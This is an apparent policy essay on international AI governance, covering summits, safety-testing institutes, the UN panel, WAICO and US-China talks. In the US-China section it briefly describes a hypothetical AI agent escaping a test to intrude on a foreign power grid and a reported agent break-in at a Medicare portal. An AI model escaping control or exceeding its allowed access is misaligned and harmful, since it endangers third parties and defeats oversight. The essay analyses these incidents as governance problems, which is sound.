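A lead body could help when everyone is waiting for someone else to act. The UN's proposed AI office is a natural candidate, since the advisory body meant it to bring coherence to the other efforts. It could keep a list of who had to do what, and call governments together if nobody else did so within, say, three days of a confirmed result.

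Such a lead body still could not make country A accept the conditions. If members gave it the power to overrule the other institutions, it would become a central authority, with the same dangers of capture and error. A reasonable compromise is to let it act for another institution only after that institution has missed a deadline. Even then, it could call a meeting or order a repeat test far more easily than inspect a company.

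A shared incident register would help with lost information. The review describes a proposal by Mulgan and others for a Global AI Observatory that would keep a standardized database of incidents. If the institutes also entered their test results in such a register, inspectors could see why a condition existed without relying on the standards body to tell them. If the register gave each recipient a second, independent chance of getting the information, again with a 10% chance of failure, each handover would fail only 1% of the time and the chain would work about 96% of the time. The register would help only when information is missing, and would not give an inspector the right to enter a building.

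Testers should also register a trial before they run it, so that a company cannot quietly discard a bad result and publish a later one. Leading medical journals have required this of clinical trials since 2005. Most of an AI register would have to stay confidential because a detailed account of how a model helped amateurs could help real attackers.

The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which Maas and Villalobos list as a promising model, shows how a duty to warn can work. States adopted it five months after Chernobyl. If a radioactive release may affect other countries, the country where the accident happened must notify them, directly or through the IAEA. But that country first judges whether the accident is serious enough to report, and it may want to keep quiet. An AI register could avoid this weakness by accepting reports directly from testers.

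Common thresholds are probably the most useful of the three remedies because governments can agree on the conditions before a test. At the Seoul summit in 2024, states said they would identify thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards, and aimed to have proposals for the next summit in France. Besides a number, they have to agree on how to combine conflicting test results, what a company must do once its model exceeds the threshold, and who can declare that it has.

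Suppose confirmation takes three weeks, convening governments takes four, writing conditions takes six and preparing inspections takes three, for a total of 16 weeks. A central body with a permanent board might convene its members in one week and finish in 13, saving three weeks. If governments had agreed on the conditions beforehand, separate institutions could go straight from confirmation to preparing inspections and finish in six weeks, saving ten.

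Agreeing on thresholds early exposes scientists to pressure. If a ratio of 3 automatically delays a release, the scientists who decide between 2.9 and 3.1 are making a decision worth a lot of money, and companies and governments will press them. Publishing the method beforehand that they will use to combine trials would leave less room for pressure. Thresholds also don't help with a danger that nobody foresaw, so governments would still need a lead body to convene them in that case.

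A company could do a lot of harm in six weeks, so the first credible result should put the release on hold until the institutes confirm or reject that result. This could be unfair to the company if the first test was wrong. In the example, the hold would delay an innocent company's release by three weeks if confirmation went as planned. A proposal by Gutierrez, which the review also describes, would let developers contest an international alert before an arbitration board. Country A would have to write the hold into its own law before the test, because an international alert alone could not stop the release.

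## How to tell complementary fragmentation from conflict

If two groups of countries set contradictory conditions for the same AI model, their institutions are working against each other. If one group tests whether the model can help with biological weapons, the other tests its hacking ability, and they exchange results, both groups are safer. Neither arrangement has a central body, so the absence of one is weak evidence of how well the institutions work together.

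Political scientists who study environmental treaties have also had to tell complementary fragmentation from conflict. *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes three types of fragmentation by how the institutions are nested, whether their norms conflict and which actors support them.

| | Synergistic | Cooperative | Conflictive |
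|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting | One core institution, with the others closely tied to it | A core, with the others loosely tied to it | Largely unrelated institutions |
| Norms | Core norms form one system | Core norms do not conflict | Core norms conflict |
| Actors | All relevant actors support the same institutions | Some stay outside the main institutions but cooperate | Major actors support different institutions |

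The ozone regime is their example of synergistic fragmentation. Countries had to ratify each amendment to the Montreal Protocol separately, so by 1999 there were five overlapping groups of members, one for the original protocol and one for each of four amendments. But the same convention and protocol governed all five groups, and no significant institution outside these two treaties dealt with the ozone layer.

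The rules on plant genetic resources are an example of conflictive fragmentation. The Convention on Biological Diversity affirms each state's rights over the plants on its territory, while a WTO agreement strengthens companies' patents on discoveries made from those plants. Countries then signed further regional and bilateral agreements to reinforce whichever approach they preferred.

The types can also coexist. In 2009, Biermann and colleagues found all three types in climate policy, though they called it cooperative overall. The United States belonged to the UN climate convention but not to its Kyoto Protocol. It also backed an Asia-Pacific partnership whose founders knowingly dropped the UN distinction between industrialized and developing countries.

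Biermann and colleagues argue that moderate fragmentation can have large drawbacks and benefits, while high fragmentation probably makes governance worse. This claim is separate from the typology, which only describes how institutions relate. *Institutional Fragmentation* suggests that scholars have held back theory in this field by mixing description with judgments about which architecture is better. If we called a system synergistic only when it worked well, we couldn't test whether synergy improves governance.

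### Five tests for AI

The three criteria are too general to apply directly to AI institutions, but each suggests things that an observer could check.

| Test | Sign that institutions complement each other | Sign of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of evaluations (nesting) | One institute accepts another's test results | Each ignores the other's results or demands a full repeat |
| Incident data (nesting) | Reports reach every institution that can use them | Institutions keep reports from each other |
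| Duties (norms) | A developer can obey both sets of rules | Obeying one means breaking the other |
| Membership (actors) | States join both bodies, or outsiders still cooperate | Joining one costs a state its place in the other |
| Support (actors) | Members keep funding and staffing the older body | Members move money and experts to a rival |

Who recognizes whom matters as well as the number of recognition agreements. Suppose there are five AI safety institutes, each of which could recognize the results of the other four, making 20 possible acts of recognition. Eight of these occur if the institutes split into two separate camps, with three recognizing each other and the remaining two doing the same. Eight also occur if the only mutual recognition is between one central institute and each of the other four, which connects all five.

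An observer should also check how institutions use their legal powers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that Article 78(5) of the act allows EU regulators to share incident information with their American counterparts. That makes cooperation possible, but better evidence of it would be how many reports they have shared, how quickly, and whether the Americans used them.

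Two rules can differ in strictness without contradicting each other. If one country requires two weeks of testing and another requires twelve, a developer can obey both by testing for twelve. A contradiction nearly arose in 2026, when a US order barred foreign use of two Anthropic models. If the order had lasted from June into August, when the European Commission's power to evaluate such models began, Anthropic would have needed an exemption from Washington before European officials could test them.

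International AI bodies impose few contradictory duties today, mostly because few of them impose binding duties. Contradictions could become more common as the rules get stronger.

Withdrawal of support is the hardest sign to interpret, because governments cut budgets for many reasons. Suppose ten states join a new AI body and six of them cut their contributions to an older body within two years. If six of ten similar states that did not join also cut theirs, the new body probably wasn't the cause. A public threat is clearer evidence. In 2007, the EU threatened to boycott the next session of an American-led climate forum, and Germany's environment minister said that session depended on a result at the UN talks in Bali.

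Institutions can pass all five tests and still govern badly. If every country accepts the results of one careless institute, the system is well integrated, but a dangerous model that the institute misses can enter every market.

### What a map of institutions can show

The inventory of more than a hundred AI institutions mentioned at the start comes from *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (2025), by Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg. That paper builds on the research agenda in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023), which separates mapping and explaining AI governance from judging it.

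In an earlier conference paper, Geith describes a regime complex along four dimensions, which are roughly how many institutions there are (scale), how much they differ (diversity), how closely packed they are (density) and whether any ranks above the rest (hierarchy). The paper uses a new dataset to follow international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024.

The 2025 study found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour, though Guey and colleagues point out that its inventory closed before the newest bodies appeared. These findings are useful for comparing AI with other issues, as Geith (2026) does in *The AI governance regime complex*. But they don't show whether the institutions help or hinder one another, because a map of functions, locations and ranks can look the same either way. Suppose two European institutes both test models for hacking, and neither has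 authority over the other. The second might use a different method, find a flaw that the first missed and report it. Or the two might compete for the same experts and reach opposite verdicts, and the developer might cite the one it prefers.

Institutions whose responsibilities overlap can complement each other or conflict. Without overlap, they rarely get in each other's way, but they cannot catch each other's mistakes. To tell complementary fragmentation from conflict, researchers would need records of the test results, incident reports and staff that move between institutions, and of complaints from developers who face incompatible demands.

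### Fifteen institutions and a second pole

Guey and colleagues add information about what institutions stand for. They selected fifteen prominent institutions and agreements, each with at least one explicit commitment on AI governance, and coded them from public documents. One score, which they call orientation, combines five themes. Each theme gets 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how much the document emphasizes it:

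orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

The EU AI Act scores −2.0, the lowest possible score. It must therefore have scored 1 on both rights and safety and 0 on the other three themes, since (0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −2.

Membership breadth runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. The formalization score gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

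| Institution or agreement | Condition for entry | Orientation | Breadth | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 AI governance initiative | Open to all | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Open to all | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Open to all | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
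| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

All four bodies that select members by shared values have negative orientation scores, and none of the four open to every state does. Only WAICO and the Chinese initiative it grew out of combine universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second pole is forming in AI governance and that WAICO would be its first standing organization.

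UNESCO's recommendation sits close to that pole. It is also open to all, gets the top score on a separate scale for development, and is only half a point below the Chinese initiative on orientation. Half a point is one step in the coding of one theme, and the draft reports no formal test of whether different coders would reach the same scores. The draft defends the distinction on the ground that UNESCO anchors its work in human rights and WAICO does not. That difference is real, but it depends on how a reader weighs a few passages.

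The formula also gives a document that fully emphasizes all five themes a score of 3 − 2 = +1, so the document appears to lean toward sovereignty and development even though it treats every theme equally.

For frontier risk, a bigger problem is that the formula can hide how much weight an institution gives to safety. A body with full marks for everything except rights scores (1 + 1 + 1) − (0 + 1) = +2. A body with full marks for sovereignty and development, but zero for rights and no mention of safety, gets the same score, (1 + 1 + 0) − (0 + 0) = +2. WAICO may be closer to the first, since the Chinese action plan announced alongside it lists "safety and controllability" among its principles.

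The selection of cases also affects the result. Guey and colleagues chose the fifteen so that Western, universal, Global South and China-led institutions were all represented. This is reasonable for illustrating differences between groups, but it also makes the sample likely to show distinct groups. Coding the full inventory would better test whether most institutions cluster around two poles or lie between them.

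The draft also compares WAICO's founding statement with treaties and laws that governments had negotiated line by line, although early declarations are usually broader. WAICO's formalization score is already out of date. The treaty signed in July provides for a secretariat and gives the organization a charter and a list of members, which should raise the score to at least 3.

Even if there are two poles, they may not be in conflict. Guey and colleagues find the most convincing reading to be that WAICO will help developing countries agree on common positions and take them to larger forums. By Biermann and colleagues' criteria, WAICO's membership suggests conflict, since its list of members included no G7 state. The norms do not clearly conflict, because a promise to help poorer countries use AI is compatible with a duty to test dangerous models. They would conflict if one body promised its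 members access to advanced models that the other body's members had agreed not to export.

### Whether rival security blocs belong in the picture

A regime complex consists of institutions that govern the same issue. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, objects that artificial general intelligence (AI that performs at or above human level across many fields) is two issues. One is commercial AI, where standards bodies, regulators and companies have overlapping rules but share some basic commitments, and Max accepts that this is a regime complex. The other is AI for military and intelligence use, where he sees opposed security architectures, such as NATO's programmes and China's, that are trying to defeat each other rather than govern a shared problem.

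The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If two testing institutes have incompatible procedures, a joint committee may be able to reconcile them. A joint committee of NATO and Chinese weapons developers would have no limits to reconcile until their governments decided to set some.

Max's explanation is partly psychological. Engineers and regulators who work together on a specific problem think about each other in concrete terms, while security planners who rarely meet their rivals think about threats and survival in the abstract. He therefore expects technical cooperation to continue alongside military competition without softening it. His main precedent is energy trade between the EU and Russia, which one study found had survived years of political crisis. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU cut its imports of Russian gas by more than half. The precedent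 now shows that commercial cooperation can survive considerable hostility but can also shrink quickly.

Max also argues that military AI lacks what a regime needs, including shared norms, openness about capabilities and means of verification. That describes the present fairly well but is a weaker argument about the future. The United States and Russia each had thousands of warheads meant for the other, yet they agreed on limits and let each other's inspectors count missiles. They negotiated verification along with the limits, so its absence beforehand did not prevent an agreement.

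The objection applies to autonomous weapons, offensive hacking programmes and attempts to steal a rival's model weights. It also applies to chip export controls meant to keep a rival behind. It does not apply to common formats for incident reports, research on test methods or rules for models on sale to the public, where one country usually loses nothing if another does well.

Much of frontier AI governance lies between these groups, because the same model can help a hospital protect its computers and help an army attack someone else's. Loss of control makes the division even less clear. Two governments competing for a military lead could both be harmed by a system that neither could stop, so they share that issue even if they distrust each other about everything else.

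Governments can also move a task from one side to the other. Max describes how states reclassify commercial technology as a security matter, as the United States did with advanced chips in 2022. The same can happen to testing. When institutes publish their methods, a foreign institute can repeat a test and find a mistake. If a government classifies the methods, as the United States had done with its testing process by mid-2026, foreign institutes can check much less, and outsiders have more trouble telling whether the two countries' tests complement or contradict each other.

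## What the record since 2023 shows

The first AI safety summit met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Governments have since created a network of testing institutes, a UN scientific panel and a Chinese-led organization. The record is now sufficient to apply the five tests of fit: whether institutions recognize each other's evaluations, share incident data, impose compatible duties, have members in common and keep their members' support.

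The US government helped create most of the new bodies in 2023 and 2024. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, it has opposed some of them and kept working with others, mostly on technical questions.

| Strand | 2023–24 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Summits | Cooperative, with promises that outsiders could check | Cooperative, with few promises to check |
| AI safety institutes | Cooperative, and close to integrated | Technical work cooperative; conflict over access to models |
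| UN panel and Dialogue | Did not exist | Compatible with other bodies; opposed by the United States |
| WAICO | Did not exist | Some duplication of UN work; no clear conflict |
| US policy towards global bodies | Cooperative | Conflictive |
| US-China talks | One meeting and one pledge | Limited cooperation, separate from every other body |

### Which summit promises governments and companies kept

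The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which required little of them. At the same summit, governments commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A smaller group of governments and companies, without China, also agreed that state institutes should test new models before release.

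At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks. These explain what dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Four more companies joined later. Governments promised to work on thresholds for severe risk. Both the companies and the governments aimed to do this by the next summit, in France.

| Summit | Commitment | What followed |
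|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | An international scientific report | Interim edition in May 2024, full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | State testing before release | British and American institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024; British access became uncertain in 2026 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Company safety frameworks | 12 of the 20 companies had published one by the end of 2025 |
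| Seoul, May 2024 | Government proposals for risk thresholds | None in the Paris summit's statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | No duty specific enough to check |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Companies to share data on how people use AI and test models in more languages | Too early to judge |

The promises that people kept were mostly ones they could keep alone. Bengio's group had a chair, a secretariat and a deadline, and a company can publish its own framework without asking anybody. The thresholds required governments to agree, and no official was responsible for drafting them. Publication is also a weak test of whether a company kept its promise, since several companies later weakened the commitments in their frameworks.

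Later summits attracted more signatures, but their texts committed signatories to less. About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, and more than 80 endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The United States, which objected to international regulation, refused to sign in Paris. It signed in New Delhi a year later, although its opposition to global AI governance had not softened. Britain also refused in Paris, partly because it wanted a stronger text that said more about global governance and national security. Counting the Paris signatures therefore groups Britain with the United States, even though they refused for different reasons.

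The summit series is cooperative by the tests of fit, since rivals attend the same meetings and no summit has imposed a duty that contradicts another institution's rules. Its main failure is that each host chooses a new theme and can drop its predecessor's unfinished work. A permanent secretariat of five officials could have put the missing thresholds on the Paris agenda and published a list of the companies without frameworks. This failure is therefore an argument for a secretariat, but hardly for a central authority. Neither institution could have made the governments agree on a numerical threshold.

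Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The UN will hold its own AI dialogue in New York that year, and Britain will make frontier AI the main focus of its presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to act as an "honest broker" and draw up one set of global principles and standards. The three meetings could divide the work. For example, the Geneva summit could settle the thresholds and the G20 could endorse them. But they could equally produce three separate declarations, and no one is responsible for preventing that.

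### The institutes and the block on British testing

Britain and the United States founded the first AI safety institutes after the Bletchley summit and agreed in April 2024 to work together on tests. That November, ten members launched an international network in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The joint tests that followed are the best evidence of technical cooperation, because the institutes found weaknesses in each other's methods and changed how they ran the next round.

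The politics changed in 2025. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February. In June, the US government turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also tasked it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In December, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

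The new name describes fairly well what the members were already doing, and the testing continued. Dropping the word "safety" also helped a network with an American member survive an administration that disliked the word, which seems a reasonable trade. But a network whose purpose is measurement has less reason to say what should happen when a result is alarming.

In September 2026, the network's two strongest members came into conflict. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that the British institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the Trump administration had told both companies to hold their models back until American authorities judged them secure.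 One of the models was Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change and confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest generation of models.

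It is less clear how much access the institute regained. Narayan did not list every model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while reports of the block had named OpenAI and Anthropic. His announcement therefore does not establish that British testers have received Mythos 5.1. Ministers had also never confirmed a general loss of access, so the evidence for both the block and its removal comes largely from press reports.

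The US government may have had a good reason for the delay. If a new model is unusually good at hacking, a government could want to measure that ability before anyone abroad gets a copy or a login. But assessing that ability is the British institute's job, and it had done so for earlier models. When one member makes another wait until it has finished its own review, the two are not treating each other's evaluations as equivalent.

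The network's other members provided no backup. In a letter published in September, the British institute said that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Ten institutes can catch each other's mistakes only if at least two of them can examine the model. In this case, all the foreign institutes depended on one developer for access, and that developer depended on one government.

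An international body with a treaty right to test would have had more secure access than Britain has. British access rests on voluntary agreements with the companies, so the US government needed only to make a request. With a treaty in place, it would have had to break the treaty or withdraw. But most of the body's testers would have been foreign nationals, so an order like the American one of June 2026 could have shut them out too. Narayan's assessment was that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

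### Two scientific reports and a Dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must produce a yearly policy-relevant summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without prescribing policy. Military AI is outside the panel's mandate. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments and other interested groups that ends with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs.

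The General Assembly appointed the panel's experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The resolution had scheduled the first Dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva, and the panel's first report was to be one of its inputs. That left the panel less than five months to organize itself and assess all non-military AI.

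Bengio's International AI Safety Report already covered some of the same topics as the UN panel. It deals only with general-purpose AI and concentrates on risks, so it can go deeper into questions such as whether a model helps people make weapons. The UN panel must also cover jobs, inequality and development. Bengio's group also issued two shorter updates in late 2025 because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report.

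| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit | General Assembly resolution |
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Governments involved | About 30 | All UN members |
| Secretariat | Britain's AI Security Institute | UN |
| Position of the United States | Backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one | Voted against the panel |

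The UN panel and the Safety Report can complement each other if the panel explains what the report's technical findings mean for countries that had no part in it. Bengio's involvement in both makes this easier, but it also makes agreement between them less informative, since experts who work on both can repeat the same mistake.

If the two reports reached different conclusions on a danger such as loss of control, a government that disliked limits would quote the milder one. To address this, each report could list and explain its disagreements with the other, which needs no new institution.

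Merging the reports would save scarce experts some work and give governments one summary to read. It would probably not have won over the United States, which withheld its support from both. The merged report might also have been slower or blander if it had needed the approval of nearly 200 governments, which the Safety Report does not. So the record gives only a modest reason to have a single body for scientific assessment, even though this is the function where plans for AI institutions come closest to agreeing on one.

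The Dialogue is harder to replace. Most states had joined none of the seven initiatives in the UN's 2024 count, but all of those states can take part in the Dialogue. It cannot restrain a developer, but it lets a country such as Barbados or Zambia complain in public about a system that others built.

### Does WAICO duplicate the UN's work?

China first proposed WAICO in July 2025 (Gokce 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*), a month before the General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue. Supporters of a central UN body might argue that an earlier and stronger UN institution would have made WAICO unnecessary, and the dates partly support them. But China continued with WAICO for another year after the UN bodies existed, so the lack of a universal forum cannot fully explain why it was created.

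It is still unclear whether WAICO's founding agreement is in force, but Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists the original signatories. Ten are African, including Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa. Only four of the 29 (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya) had signed the Bletchley Declaration, so WAICO brings in many countries that the early safety summits left out.

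Kenya and Brazil joined the Chinese-led body without having to give up their places in Western-led ones. Kenya is the most interesting case because it was also a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes. Brazil adheres to the OECD AI Principles. If either country later had to choose between the Chinese-led and Western-led bodies, that would be strong evidence that the two conflict.

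WAICO's relations with the UN look friendly so far. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the organization's members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. This is weak evidence, because such a promise is easy to make and Xinhua is China's state news agency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres's attendance at the signing is better evidence, since he would have been unlikely to attend if he had seen the organization as an attempt to replace the UN's own work. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's earlier AI governance initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

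Some duplication is still likely. WAICO aims to help poorer countries build AI skills, and the UN's advisory body had proposed a network and a fund for the same purpose. Two training programmes do little harm if they teach different people, and a second donor can be welcome. But small ministries would have to deal with both.

WAICO would work against the UN if its members adopted standards that contradicted the UN's, or moved money and staff out of UN programmes. Neither has clearly happened, though the organization is only months old. It matters more for frontier risk that WAICO has no testing programme comparable to the institutes' network and no stated limit on frontier systems. It could duplicate much of the UN's development work without changing the risk from dangerous models.

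### What the United States rejects and what it accepts

In 2023 and 2024, the United States mostly built institutions. President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and the US hosted the launch of the international network of AI safety institutes. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. Each country supported the other's resolution, which is a strong sign that their norms were compatible.

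Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. In September 2026 Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme". Two months later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but also said "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI.

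Judged by political support, the current arrangement is conflictive fragmentation. The country with most of the leading developers opposes giving any global body authority over them, and it voted against a panel that can only write reports.

But the administration's actions have been less uniform than its speeches. It kept its testing centre in the international network, signed the New Delhi declaration, restored Britain's access and opened talks with China. In each case, the United States still decides what it provides, and it can stop a joint test, ignore a declaration or end a dialogue without breaking a binding rule.

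This pattern suggests that if a central body with real authority had existed in 2025, the administration would probably have treated it as it treated the World Health Organization and announced that it was leaving. The administration might have stayed in a body without authority, but the result would have resembled the present arrangement. An opponent of fragmentation can reply that leaving a central body takes time and attracts criticism, whereas nobody notices when a government stops sending its best people to an informal network. Both effects are real, and no AI institution has yet been strong enough to show which is larger.

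### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. No second round followed before President Biden left office, but in November 2024 he and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

In September 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry announced a "first" dialogue on AI with the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under the two countries' trade consultations, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng in charge. The count did not include the earlier Geneva meeting, which a standing institution would at least have kept on record.

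After the summit in Washington later that month, each government published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which agree in substance on an exchange of views about risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November, and China said "in" November. The American account uses the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese account uses "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not adopt it.

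**The incident channel still needs prompt information.** Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might suspect a deliberate attack. An early call from Washington could calm them, but somebody there would first have to know what happened.

Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need a system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. The Australian case shows why company reporting matters. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to document its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal, and a hotline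 between governments would have carried no report of it during that time.

Experts also disagree about which incidents the channel should cover. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorized access to websites in the other country could be enough to use it. His threshold would give officials earlier warnings but many more false alarms. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the channel.

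Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments mean this, it goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear pledge.

It is hard to tell whether they do. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China said in its account that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The article also asks what human involvement would mean. A commander might have to approve each strike, or might approve a whole operation once and leave the rest to the machine, which would permit most of what critics of autonomous weapons fear.

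The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri wanted them to go further, arguing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that they should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

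That would bring the dialogue's work close to that of the institutes' network, which has an American member but no Chinese one. If the American testing centre took part in both, it could share methods between them without a treaty. So far, the dialogue has no formal link to the network, the UN panel or WAICO.

Running the dialogue through trade consultations puts it in the hands of powerful officials who meet often. But a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt talks about safety, and the two countries' trade truce runs only until January 2027. There is some evidence that the talks can continue despite trade disputes. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders discussed AI anyway.

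Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can support. If he is right, a central body would have added little between the two countries. It would have added more for countries such as Australia, which a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped.

### The best case for each side

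People who think these institutions complement each other can cite several results. The Bletchley summit commissioned the Safety Report, Britain's institute supplied its secretariat, and the report's chair now sits on the UN panel. The Seoul summit led to the network of institutes, whose members improved their tests by comparing them. Kenya belongs to both the network and WAICO. The most serious dispute, over British testing, apparently ended about two weeks after it became public.

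The strongest part of this case concerns the United States, which voted against the UN panel but signed the New Delhi declaration and talks to China. If there had been only a single organization, the United States might not have taken part at all.

The argument that these institutions conflict begins with gaps in coordination. Governments have not agreed on the thresholds they promised in Seoul. None of these bodies requires its members to send incident reports to one another. Kenya is almost the only member that WAICO and the network share. When the US government wanted to keep new models from foreign testers, it did not need a vote or a public explanation.

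For frontier risk, this second case is stronger. Most of the successes on the other side are reports, meetings and shared methods, which require little of governments. Outside testers need access to a model before release to discover a danger in time to prevent it, and shared methods are much less useful to them without that access. In September 2026, it depended on one government's permission.

A central body would not necessarily have done better, because the models would still have been in the United States. At most, a treaty could have delayed a block. The United States had to give a year's notice to leave the World Health Organization. A treaty right to test models with the same notice period would have lasted many times longer than the block on Britain did, provided that the US government obeyed the treaty in the meantime. To create such a right, an American president would have needed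 the support of 67 senators, or another legal route that the next president could not undo in a day.

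## Building a central body step by step or at a founding moment

A treaty that lets a global body test AI models would achieve little unless the United States signs it, and the Trump administration opposes giving any such body that authority. Supporters of a central body disagree about how to create one. Incrementalists would start with few members or light duties and add powers as governments come to trust the body. Others hope for a founding moment, a short period, usually after a crisis, when states create an institution with broad powers from the start.

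### The case for each strategy

Incrementalists propose tasks that governments could start now. According to a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica has proposed "minimal viable interoperability". Before the 2027 Global Dialogue, countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in several languages. They would then work towards recognizing each other's tests, audits and certificates. Each step makes the next one easier, because countries that classify incidents the same way can compare their reports, and a country that has seen another's reports has some basis for trusting its tests.

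The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) contains a similar plan, in which the Dialogue would produce a roadmap with a common framework for evaluating frontier models.

Governments can take all of these steps without giving up any authority, which makes the steps feasible. For the same reason, they reveal little about whether a powerful member will comply at the hard step, when the body first tells it to do something it does not want to do.

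Advocates of a founding moment think that waiting makes a central body harder to create, because companies grow, governments come to depend on them, and officials at a weak institution learn to defend it. Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and points out that the League of Nations followed the First World War and the UN followed the Second. He adds that when governments discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, they neither wanted an ambitious new institution nor had the money for one.

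Building a central body step by step may also be too slow. If the body takes ten years to acquire real powers, an AI ability that doubles every year will have grown about a thousandfold by then.

Both sides can appeal to a dilemma that Chesterman and Maas take from David Collingridge's work on the social control of technology. Early in a technology's development, rules are easy to impose, but nobody knows which ones are needed. Later the risks are clearer, but acting on them is harder. An incrementalist concludes that the first rules should be light. An advocate of a founding moment concludes that governments should create the authority early, while they still can, and let it work out the rules.

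### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

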